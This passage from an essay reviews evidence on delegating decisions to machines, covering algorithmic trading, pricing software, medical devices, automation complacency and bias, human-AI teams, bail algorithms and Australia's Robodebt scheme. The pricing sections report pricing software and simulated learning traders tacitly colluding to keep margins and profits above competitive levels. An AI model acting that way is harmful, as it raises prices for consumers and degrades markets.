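| Kept by whoever posted the quote | +0.35 | +0.76 | +1.03 |
| Lost to price movements | −0.53 | −1.07 | −1.39 |
| Effective half-spread | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.35 (could be chance) |

In the two fifths with the smallest stocks, none of the effects was distinguishable from zero. Most of those stocks got autoquote on the last day, so there were few differences in start dates to compare.

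Algorithmic trading therefore made shares in large companies cheaper to trade. A rise of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading during those months would have cut the half-spread by about 0.8 basis points from an average of about 3.6, saving an investor roughly 80 cents on a $10,000 trade. This is probably because a program can replace an old quote before a better-informed trader takes advantage of it.

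The first row of the table shows that those who posted quotes earned more on each trade, so investors got only part of the benefit. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition from programs to reduce what dealers earned instead. Their explanation is that good programs took time and money to build, so the few firms that had them faced little competition at first.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

 

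Within each stock, the start of autoquote correlated at only 0.03 with the measure of algorithmic trading, so the estimate could be far off. Autoquote may also have narrowed spreads directly, since fresher quotes help human traders too.

Evidence from elsewhere mostly agrees with theirs. Boehmer, Fong and Wu, in *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, studied 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011, using the date when each exchange began letting traders place their computers next to its own. Algorithmic trading made trading cheaper on average and prices more informative, but also made prices more volatile over short periods. Moriyasu, Wee and Yu found that algorithmic trading narrows spreads much less after large market declines, when many investors most want to sell. *Ultra-Fast Activity and Intraday Market Quality* (2018) contradicts the favourable results more directly, finding wider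 spreads and fewer shares on offer at the best prices in the parts of the trading day when machines were most active.

The autoquote comparison also cannot detect a risk to the whole market. If trading programs made a crash more likely for every stock, early and late adopters would be affected equally and the estimated effect would be zero. The savings it measured therefore count as a benefit in the net-benefit sum, and crashes such as those of 1987 and 2010 must be counted separately as harms.

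### Races for a stale quote

A program that can quickly cancel its own outdated quotes can also quickly trade against other traders' outdated quotes. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that prices which move together over periods long enough for people to follow do not move together over thousandths of a second. When one price moves first, the quotes on related securities are briefly out of date.

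Suppose a share is worth £10.00 and a dealer's program offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. Then the price of a stock-index contract jumps in another market, and every fast firm calculates that the share is now worth £10.04. The dealer's program sends a cancellation, and five other firms send orders to buy at £10.01. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a buy order arrives first, the firm that sent it gets shares worth £10,040 for £10,010, and the dealer loses £30.

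If all six are equally fast, the dealer loses five races out of six, at an average cost of £25 a race. To cover these losses, the dealer charges a wider spread to everyone, including pension funds that never race. Each firm can improve its chances by buying a faster connection, but once they have all paid for one, the odds are the same as before.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often this happens. Ordinary market data show only the winner's trade, so they used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. They found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths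 of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

An average race was worth only about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change), so the £30 example is unusually large. But the races add up to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races work like a tax of 0.5 basis points (0.005%) on trading, and that a market design without them would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%.

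Budish and colleagues propose such a design. The exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. In the example, the dealer's program would have time to cancel. If it failed to, the five buyers would have to compete on price rather than speed, which would push the price towards £10.04.

These findings are compatible with the savings from autoquote, because Hendershott and colleagues compared more algorithmic trading with less, while Aquilina and colleagues compared today's electronic markets with better-designed ones. Programs can make trading cheaper than clerks did and still cost investors more than necessary. Budish and colleagues suggest changing the rules under which the programs compete, while still leaving the trading to them.

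### Pricing programs that stop competing

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so researchers can study their pricing in detail. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, 2024) examined what happened to their margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost.

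The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which is less likely to reflect local conditions.

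Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. In a 2020 version of the paper, that increase was 28% and began about a year after both had adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if it had merely predicted demand better.

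This can happen without any agreement. A station that cuts its price wins customers until its rival responds. If the rival responds the next day, the cut may be profitable, but if software matches it within minutes, the station gets a lower margin and hardly any new customers. Both stations then do better by keeping prices high. A simple matching rule would be enough to produce this result, though the delay of a year fits better with programs that learned over time. Emilio Calvano and colleagues had found such learning in simulations, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices.

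*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes similar results from Dou and colleagues, who studied programs that learn to trade on private information. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating. Some traded cautiously while prices stayed within a certain range and aggressively when prices left it. Others gave up on aggressive trading too early, after a few bad results. Both kinds made too little use of their private information, so prices became less informative and trading became more expensive. In later simulations, programs sometimes learned to ride a bubble together.

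That is a problem for Hayek's argument, which depends on people moving prices by acting on what they know. The result is only theoretical and simulated so far, whereas the German study measured real prices. In Germany, most of what the station owners gained was what drivers lost, so the total of everyone's gains and losses would change little.

### The gold standard and the value of an exit

The gold standard was a rule that, like a machine, took decisions away from people, and countries gave it up at different times. A government on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. If gold flowed out of the country, the central bank had to raise interest rates or otherwise restrict money to keep the promise. Supporters valued the rule because it stopped governments from printing money at will. In the early 1930s, however, it kept money tight during mass unemployment.

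Britain and the Scandinavian countries left the gold standard in 1931, Belgium devalued in 1935, and France and the Netherlands stayed on it until 1936. *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, 1985) compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. Industrial production generally recovered more in countries whose currencies had fallen further against gold. A cheaper currency helped exports, and the central bank could let interest rates fall because it no longer had to defend the old gold price.

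Countries did not leave the gold standard in random order. Britain left because it was running out of reserves, not because its economy was about to recover, which makes the result more convincing. But British industry had done poorly in the 1920s, so it had less lost output to regain. Some of the benefit came at the expense of neighbours whose exports became less competitive. Eichengreen and Sachs nevertheless concluded that recovery would have come sooner if more countries had devalued.

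The comparison tests the value of being able to leave the gold standard. It is weak evidence on whether adopting the standard had been a mistake, since all ten countries had done so. The countries that left early could reverse the decision quickly because they still had central banks and finance ministries able to run a monetary policy. But being able to leave also has a drawback, because a promise that a government can easily drop does less to reassure its lenders.

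### Telephone operators

In an early telephone exchange, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the two lines with a cord. Automatic switches made the connection using pulses from the caller's dial. Dialing a 4 interrupted the current four times, and each interruption moved a switch one step. Together, the digits selected a line. Inventors had built such switches by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began to adopt them only in the late 1910s and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

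In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) explain the delay. Operators did much more than connect calls, and AT&T had built its equipment, billing and service around them, so it had to adapt both the switches and the company before the two would work together. Even then, automation was profitable mainly in large cities, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while a network with 10,000 has about 50 million. Many calls in a big city also passed through two exchanges and needed two operators. As switches became cheaper and networks grew, automation became worthwhile in smaller places.

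The slow spread also created a natural experiment. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched to automatic exchanges at different times between 1920 and 1940, when more than half of the network was automated. Operating telephones had been one of the most common jobs for young American women, and automation eliminated most of these jobs. Yet young women who grew up in these cities after the switch were about as likely to have work as those elsewhere. More of them became secretaries and office clerks, or worked in lower-paid services such as restaurants.

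Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to follow the women who were operators when the switches arrived, and found that ten years later these women were more likely than operators in other cities to have a lower-paid job or no job. Telephone users and AT&T could gain from automation for decades, and later cohorts found other work, but much of the harm fell on these women.

Like the comparison between stocks, the comparison between cities misses any effect that they all share. If automation in one city changed the demand for clerks across the country, the estimate would not include that change. Later cohorts also faced favourable conditions, because offices were hiring and only one occupation was disappearing. AT&T's slow pace helped too, since many operators stayed only a few years and would have left before their city was automated. A company that replaced the same number of operators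 within two or three years would have dismissed many more of them.

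## Controlled experiments on machines that decide and people who supervise them

AT&T chose which cities to automate first, and governments chose when to leave the gold standard, so the early cases may have differed from the late ones in ways that affected the outcome. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers assign the machine at random. Doctors have run large trials of devices that act on a patient's body without waiting for human approval. Psychologists have run smaller experiments on people who supervise machines, with less encouraging results.

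### A shock that nobody approves

After a heart attack, scarred muscle can set off a rhythm so fast or chaotic that the heart stops pumping blood. The patient usually faints within seconds and dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores a normal rhythm. An implantable defibrillator, a small device under the skin with a wire into the heart, times the heartbeats and gives the shock by itself. In one large trial, doctors programmed it to act when at least 18 of 24 beats came at a rate of 188 a minute or faster.

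*Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction* (Moss, Zareba and colleagues, 2002) reports MADIT-II, a trial of implanted defibrillators in heart-attack survivors whose hearts pumped weakly. *Amiodarone or an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator for congestive heart failure* (Bardy, Lee and colleagues, 2005) reports a second trial, SCD-HeFT, which enrolled people with heart failure and gave some of them amiodarone, a drug that steadies the heartbeat.

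| Trial and typical follow-up | Treatment | Patients | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADIT-II, 20 months | Defibrillator | 742 | 105 (14%) |
| | Usual care | 490 | 97 (20%) |
| SCD-HeFT, 45.5 months | Defibrillator | 829 | 182 (22%) |
| | Amiodarone | 845 | 240 (28%) |
| | Placebo | 847 | 244 (29%) |

The defibrillator cut the risk of death by 31% in MADIT-II and by 23% in SCD-HeFT. In SCD-HeFT, that meant 7.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients after five years, or one death prevented for every 14 patients given the device.

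These are some of the best results for any delegation of control, but the alternative was very weak. Patients without a device needed somebody to see them collapse and fetch a defibrillator within minutes. Only 22 of the 490 patients in MADIT-II's usual-care group received an implant during the trial. In most cases, therefore, the trials compared a machine's decision with no timely shock, so they provide little evidence on whether the device reads a heart rhythm better than a cardiologist at the bedside.

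The benefit also depended on the patient's condition. In SCD-HeFT the device cut the risk of death by 46% among people with milder symptoms but made no clear difference among those with more severe symptoms, perhaps because more of them died of a failing heart muscle, which a shock cannot repair. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial II* (2010) says the benefit in MADIT-II seems to have lasted up to eight years. Its summary of SCD-HeFT, *Sudden Cardiac Death in Heart Failure Trial* (2010), reports that the benefit may have weakened after six years, but by then more than half of the comparison patients had switched to a defibrillator.

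### Needless shocks

A defibrillator can mistake a fast but harmless rhythm for a deadly one, count each beat twice, or pick up electrical noise from a broken wire. The patient gets a painful shock while fully conscious. *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* (Poole, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that 141 of the 811 people who received a device in SCD-HeFT (17%) had at least one needless shock. In MADIT-II the share was 11.5%, and *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II* classifies almost a third of all shock episodes as needless. Rates were no better in ordinary practice, where the American College of Cardiology's *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2011) reports 7% within one year and 18% within five.

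It is hard to tell whether these shocks kill anyone. Poole and colleagues found that patients had about twice the risk of death after a needless shock, after adjusting for their health at the start. But 10 of the 87 patients who had only needless shocks died (11%), compared with 86 of the 542 who had no shocks (16%). This lower death rate doesn't show that the shocks are safe, because the patients who had them were younger and had to live long enough to receive one. The doubled risk could also arise because a worsening heart caused both the needless shock and the death.

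A third trial, MADIT-RIT, avoided this problem by giving all 1,500 patients a defibrillator and varying only the settings. Doctors programmed some devices conventionally and others to act only at 200 beats a minute or more. The higher threshold cut the rate of first needless treatments by about 79%, and 16 of the 500 patients in that group died, compared with 34 of 514 with conventional settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) treats the difference in deaths as a hypothesis for further study, which is reasonable given how few patients died. It also notes that the devices with the higher threshold gave fewer treatments for truly dangerous rhythms without apparent harm, which suggests that many such rhythms stop on their own. The Air Force's ground-collision system triggers late for a similar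 reason.

The death totals in MADIT-II and SCD-HeFT already include any deaths from needless shocks, so the lives saved are net of them. The totals leave out pain, fear and hospital stays for heart failure. In MADIT-II, 20% of defibrillator patients were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 15% of the others. Moss and colleagues suggest that patients saved by the device had more time to develop heart failure, but that the shocks may also have contributed.

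### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Trials of insulin pumps offer a fairer comparison, because people with type 1 diabetes make decisions all day that a machine can also make. Their bodies produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the eyes and kidneys over many years, and too much can make a person pass out within hours. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts its future level, and a pump delivers more or less insulin. The system regulates blood sugar much as Watt's governor regulated engine speed, although users of most systems still enter their meals.

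Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) gave a closed-loop system called Control-IQ to 112 people for six months. Another 56 people used a glucose sensor and a pump that did not adjust insulin automatically, according to the medical news site the limbic, so they made more of the dosing decisions themselves. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and ended at 59% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Time with glucose too low also fell slightly, so the improvement did not come simply from giving everyone more insulin.

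The pumps in the comparison group also could not pause insulin when low blood sugar was predicted, which 2 Minute Medicine describes as a major limitation. A pump with only that feature might have achieved part of the gain, so the trial doesn't show how much came from the rest of the automation.

Larger trials have found similar or greater benefits. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* covers 252 people aged 2 to 80. Among those who started with poor control, automation lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. In the largest trial in type 2 diabetes, with 319 participants, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation, and HbA1c fell by 0.6 percentage points more than in the comparison group, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients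 with Type 2 Diabetes*. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found an average gain of 22 percentage points in time in range.

Automated insulin systems controlled glucose better than people who were making the same decisions and had a strong motive to get them right. The systems had the advantage of working while people slept. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of trials in children, finds the largest benefit among the youngest, whose diabetes is hardest to manage by hand, and in trials where families kept the system running. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether better glucose readings lead to less kidney failure, though doctors have good reason to expect it.

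### Bainbridge's argument

A defibrillator never needs a person to take over, but most automated factories and aircraft do. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why that can go badly. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, which tend to be the easy ones. The operator must do the rest, watch the machine, and step in when it fails.

The operator is badly placed to monitor the plant or to take over in an emergency. Even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Someone who no longer runs the plant by hand loses practice and loses track of what the plant has been doing for the past few minutes. A controller can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault until it can compensate no further, so that the readings look normal until shortly before the emergency. The operator then has to handle an unusual problem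 quickly while out of practice.

Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned their work on manual equipment, and that later generations would lack that experience. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, applies her argument to current AI tools and suggests that for some tasks the machine should monitor the person, as a spell checker does.

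Her argument covers machine failures and leaves out the errors that machines prevent, so it does not establish that automation does more harm than good. It rests on the claims that people supervise reliable machines poorly and that their skills fade, both of which researchers can test.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the first claim in 1993. Volunteers with no flying experience used a simulated cockpit display to steer and manage fuel by hand while a program watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the program missed a fault, and the volunteer was supposed to notice.

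The program caught a constant 87.5% or 56% of the faults for some volunteers, and alternated between those two rates every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant program noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, while those with the alternating program noticed about 82%. Psychologists call this drop in monitoring "automation complacency".

What is called complacency may be a sensible use of attention. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges easily caught the program's failures, whether or not its reliability was steady. People with several tasks seem to look less often at the one that rarely requires action.

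If the program catches a share r of the faults and the person notices a share d of the rest, the share that both miss is

(1 − r)(1 − d)

If a steady program catches 87.5% of faults and the person supervising it notices 33% of the rest, about 8.4% of all faults get past both. The changeable program caught only about 72% on average, but with a person noticing 82% of the rest, only 5.1% got past both. On the same assumptions, a steady program would need to catch more than about 92% of faults for it and its inattentive supervisor to miss fewer than the changeable program and its alert one. Many automatic systems are far more reliable than that, and for them complacency reduces the benefit of automation without cancelling it. The exception is a machine whose rare failures do far more damage than the everyday errors it prevents.

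### Following advice against the evidence

Supervisors can also make mistakes by believing the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended responses. They told the students that the computer could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

Six times, the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students who had the computer responded correctly to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The correct reading was on the screen, so these errors, known as automation bias, did not result from a lack of information.

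Automation bias evidently affects trained professionals as well as students in a laboratory, who risk nothing by being wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%, while those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The doctors might have thought again if they had been treating a real patient.

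Neither experiment estimates the net effect of having an adviser, because the researchers chose how often it would be wrong. If a real adviser was wrong in only one case in a thousand, its users could follow every mistake and still do better than they would alone.

### Which skills fade

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots forget by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switching off more and more of the automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental work that usually accompanies hand flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. The crew of Air France 447 had to fly by hand and diagnose faulty readings at the same time. Pilots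 who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

This partly supports Bainbridge but suggests a different remedy. If an airline responded by having pilots fly more approaches by hand, they would be practising the skill that lasted best. The study was small. It also tested each pilot only once, so Casner and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots had lost these mental skills or had never been good at them.

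Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of 19 experienced doctors before and after their four Polish clinics began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

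This was an observational study, and critics pointed out that other things changed besides the use of AI. The clinics did a total of 1,382 colonoscopies with and without AI in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed, and three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill.

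The AI-assisted examinations in the second period give a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the same clinics' rate without AI a few months earlier. In a meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials, Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) had found that such AI raises detection from about 36% to 44%. Either the doctors' skill fell so much that the AI could not make up for it, or busier clinics and different patients lowered the rate both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely. A proper test would assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform with the AI off.

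### People and AI making decisions together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people and machines working together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are better than the AI at a task seem to be better at judging when the AI is wrong. Combining the two also tended to worsen performance on decisions and improve it on creative tasks, such as writing a text, although relatively few of the experiments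 covered creative work.

Requiring a person's approval can worsen the results of a good machine. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. Its supervisor corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes but also overrules 8 of the correct answers, so together they get only 87 right. Overrides improve results only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the machine improves because fewer errors are left to correct.

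The AI systems in the meta-analysis are several generations old. Newer studies suggest that stronger models do not automatically make human-AI pairs perform better. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Many of those who consulted a model left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from those it offered. These models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details.

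The Swedish MASAI trial shows that AI and radiologists can work well together when their roles are carefully designed. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women having breast screening to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or a method in which AI gave each scan a risk score and only high-risk scans went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. In 2026 the researchers reported that slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the method did not achieve fewer readings by missing cancers.

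In MASAI, the AI decided how much human attention each scan would get, but a radiologist still read every one. Radiologists spent their time where mistakes were most likely, instead of checking a long series of answers that were nearly all correct. This avoids much of the monitoring problem that Parasuraman and colleagues found. But the trial randomised women, not radiologists. If working with AI weakened the radiologists' skill, they could have read scans less well in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

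### Rare disasters and effects on a whole society

A trial in which no serious harm occurs is weak evidence about rare harms. If an event does not occur in N years of use, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/N a year. Brown and colleagues followed 112 closed-loop users for half a year, or 56 patient-years, and saw no episodes of severely low blood sugar, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per 100 patient-years. In the later trial comparing automation with injections, such episodes did occur with automation, at 1.82 per 100 patient-years.

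Common failures, which affect every user at once, are much harder to rule out. All 112 users had the same software at the same time, so the trial provided half a year of evidence about such failures rather than 56 years. In the hypothetical organisation where delegation broke even at one common failure every 33 years, managers would need about 100 years without one to show with 95% confidence that they happen less often than that.

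A trial also cannot find faults in software released after it ends. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration reported 224 injuries linked to a new version of a phone app for the model of pump that Brown and colleagues had tested. This version, released after their trial, kept crashing and restarting, and its constant communication with the pump drained the pump's battery.

Trials, like the comparisons between stocks and between cities, miss effects that reach everyone. Researchers could randomise hospitals instead of patients to learn whether AI weakens staff skills, but if medical schools everywhere stopped teaching students to read scans unaided, no comparison group would remain.

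Small trials can even be misleading when a product is harmless only while few people use it. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. A trial that gave the software to one station in each town would have shown no increase, and a regulator relying on it would have approved software that raised prices once both stations had it.

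## Public decisions made by formula and software: comparative studies and inquiries

Governments delegate decisions about people's money and freedom to formulas and software, and the evidence on the results is mixed. When researchers give the same cases to experts and to a formula, the formula usually does at least as well. But official inquiries have described systems that issued demands for money to people who owed none, or helped to convict people who had stolen nothing.

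### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of whether experts or statistical formulas better predict human behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In one, a formula predicted students' college grades from only their high-school rank and aptitude test score. Counsellors who had the same information and also interviewed each student did no better.

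Meehl asked how best to combine information, regardless of who collects it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as informal human judgement and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure, such as an equation. A prediction is still mechanical if the equation includes an interviewer's rating of a patient's mood.

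*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those made mechanically, such as by formula, and found the mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were about equal, which still favours the formula if it costs less. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, perhaps because vivid impressions distracted them from duller but more predictive facts. Experts, unlike formulas, may also give different answers when given the same facts.

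These studies cover questions that come up often enough for a statistician to fit a formula, and whose answers somebody later recorded. Meehl described an exception in which a formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Overriding a formula makes sense when people can recognise such cases.

### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

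When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court if released. If an algorithm would have recommended release, nobody can check that recommendation against an outcome.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, worked around this problem using data from New York City, where some judges release more people than others and cases are assigned to them largely by chance.

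Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their court dates. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss theirs. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. If 7 of those ten missed court, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free, of whom 11 missed court, 4 fewer than under the stricter judge. The records contain every outcome needed for this comparison, because the algorithm chose only among people the lenient judge had released.

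In their best-known simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues let the algorithm make all the decisions. They estimated that it could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear, and reduce racial disparities at the same time. The main figures label failure to appear as "crime" because it was the only risk that New York law let these judges consider.

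Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so for the simulation they assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. If judges jailed some of them for good reasons that weren't recorded, the estimate is too favourable to the algorithm. The comparison of lenient and strict judges doesn't need this assumption, and it also favoured the algorithm.

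### What judges did with the scores

Courts that adopt such algorithms normally give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep those with low scores out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

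The judges had taken some account of the scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to imprisonment to fewer than half of all the offenders for whom the tool recommended one. They were also lenient with many young offenders who had high scores.

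Whether judges were wrong to be lenient with young offenders depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, so a court that cares only about future crime would imprison more of them, but many judges think the young are less to blame. A study that rates judges only on how well they predict crime would count this leniency as error. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the risk scores, young offenders' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders. It actually rose by 4.

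Bail allows a cleaner test of overrides because the law gives judges a narrower goal. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges saw a risk score but often departed from it. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from differences between judges who received similar cases by chance.

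The judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have recognised more of the relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a survey, they said they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the algorithm had. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. A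 court that wanted to let only skilled judges override the algorithm would therefore have to measure judges' results.

A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the judge new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that leniency becomes less risky for judges, because a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame if the released defendant commits a crime. This differs from automation bias because the judge doesn't have to trust the recommendation to be influenced by it.

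### Robodebt

Australia pays its main working-age benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what a person earns in that fortnight. From July 2015, under a scheme the press called Robodebt, the government compared these payments with yearly income from tax records. When the two did not match and the recipient did not supply better information, software divided the income evenly over the fortnights and issued a demand for the apparent overpayment.

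In a made-up case, a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then stops work and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The rules let her earn A$200 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and take away 50 cents for each dollar above that. Her yearly income is A$20,800, or A$800 a fortnight when averaged over all 26. The software treats her as having earned A$800 in each fortnight on benefit, so her false debt is

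13 × 0.5 × (800 − 200) = A$3,900

She owes nothing, although every step of the arithmetic is correct. The mistake is treating an average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

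A person accused of being overpaid needed payslips, possibly from years ago, to clear herself. The government pursued supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Officials had used income averages before, but mainly as a sign that they should investigate. Removing most of the investigative work let the department go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

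By November 2019 the Australian government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned that income averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. The scheme ended only after a Federal Court challenge in which the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

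The Royal Commission's report was released in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the day of its release, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

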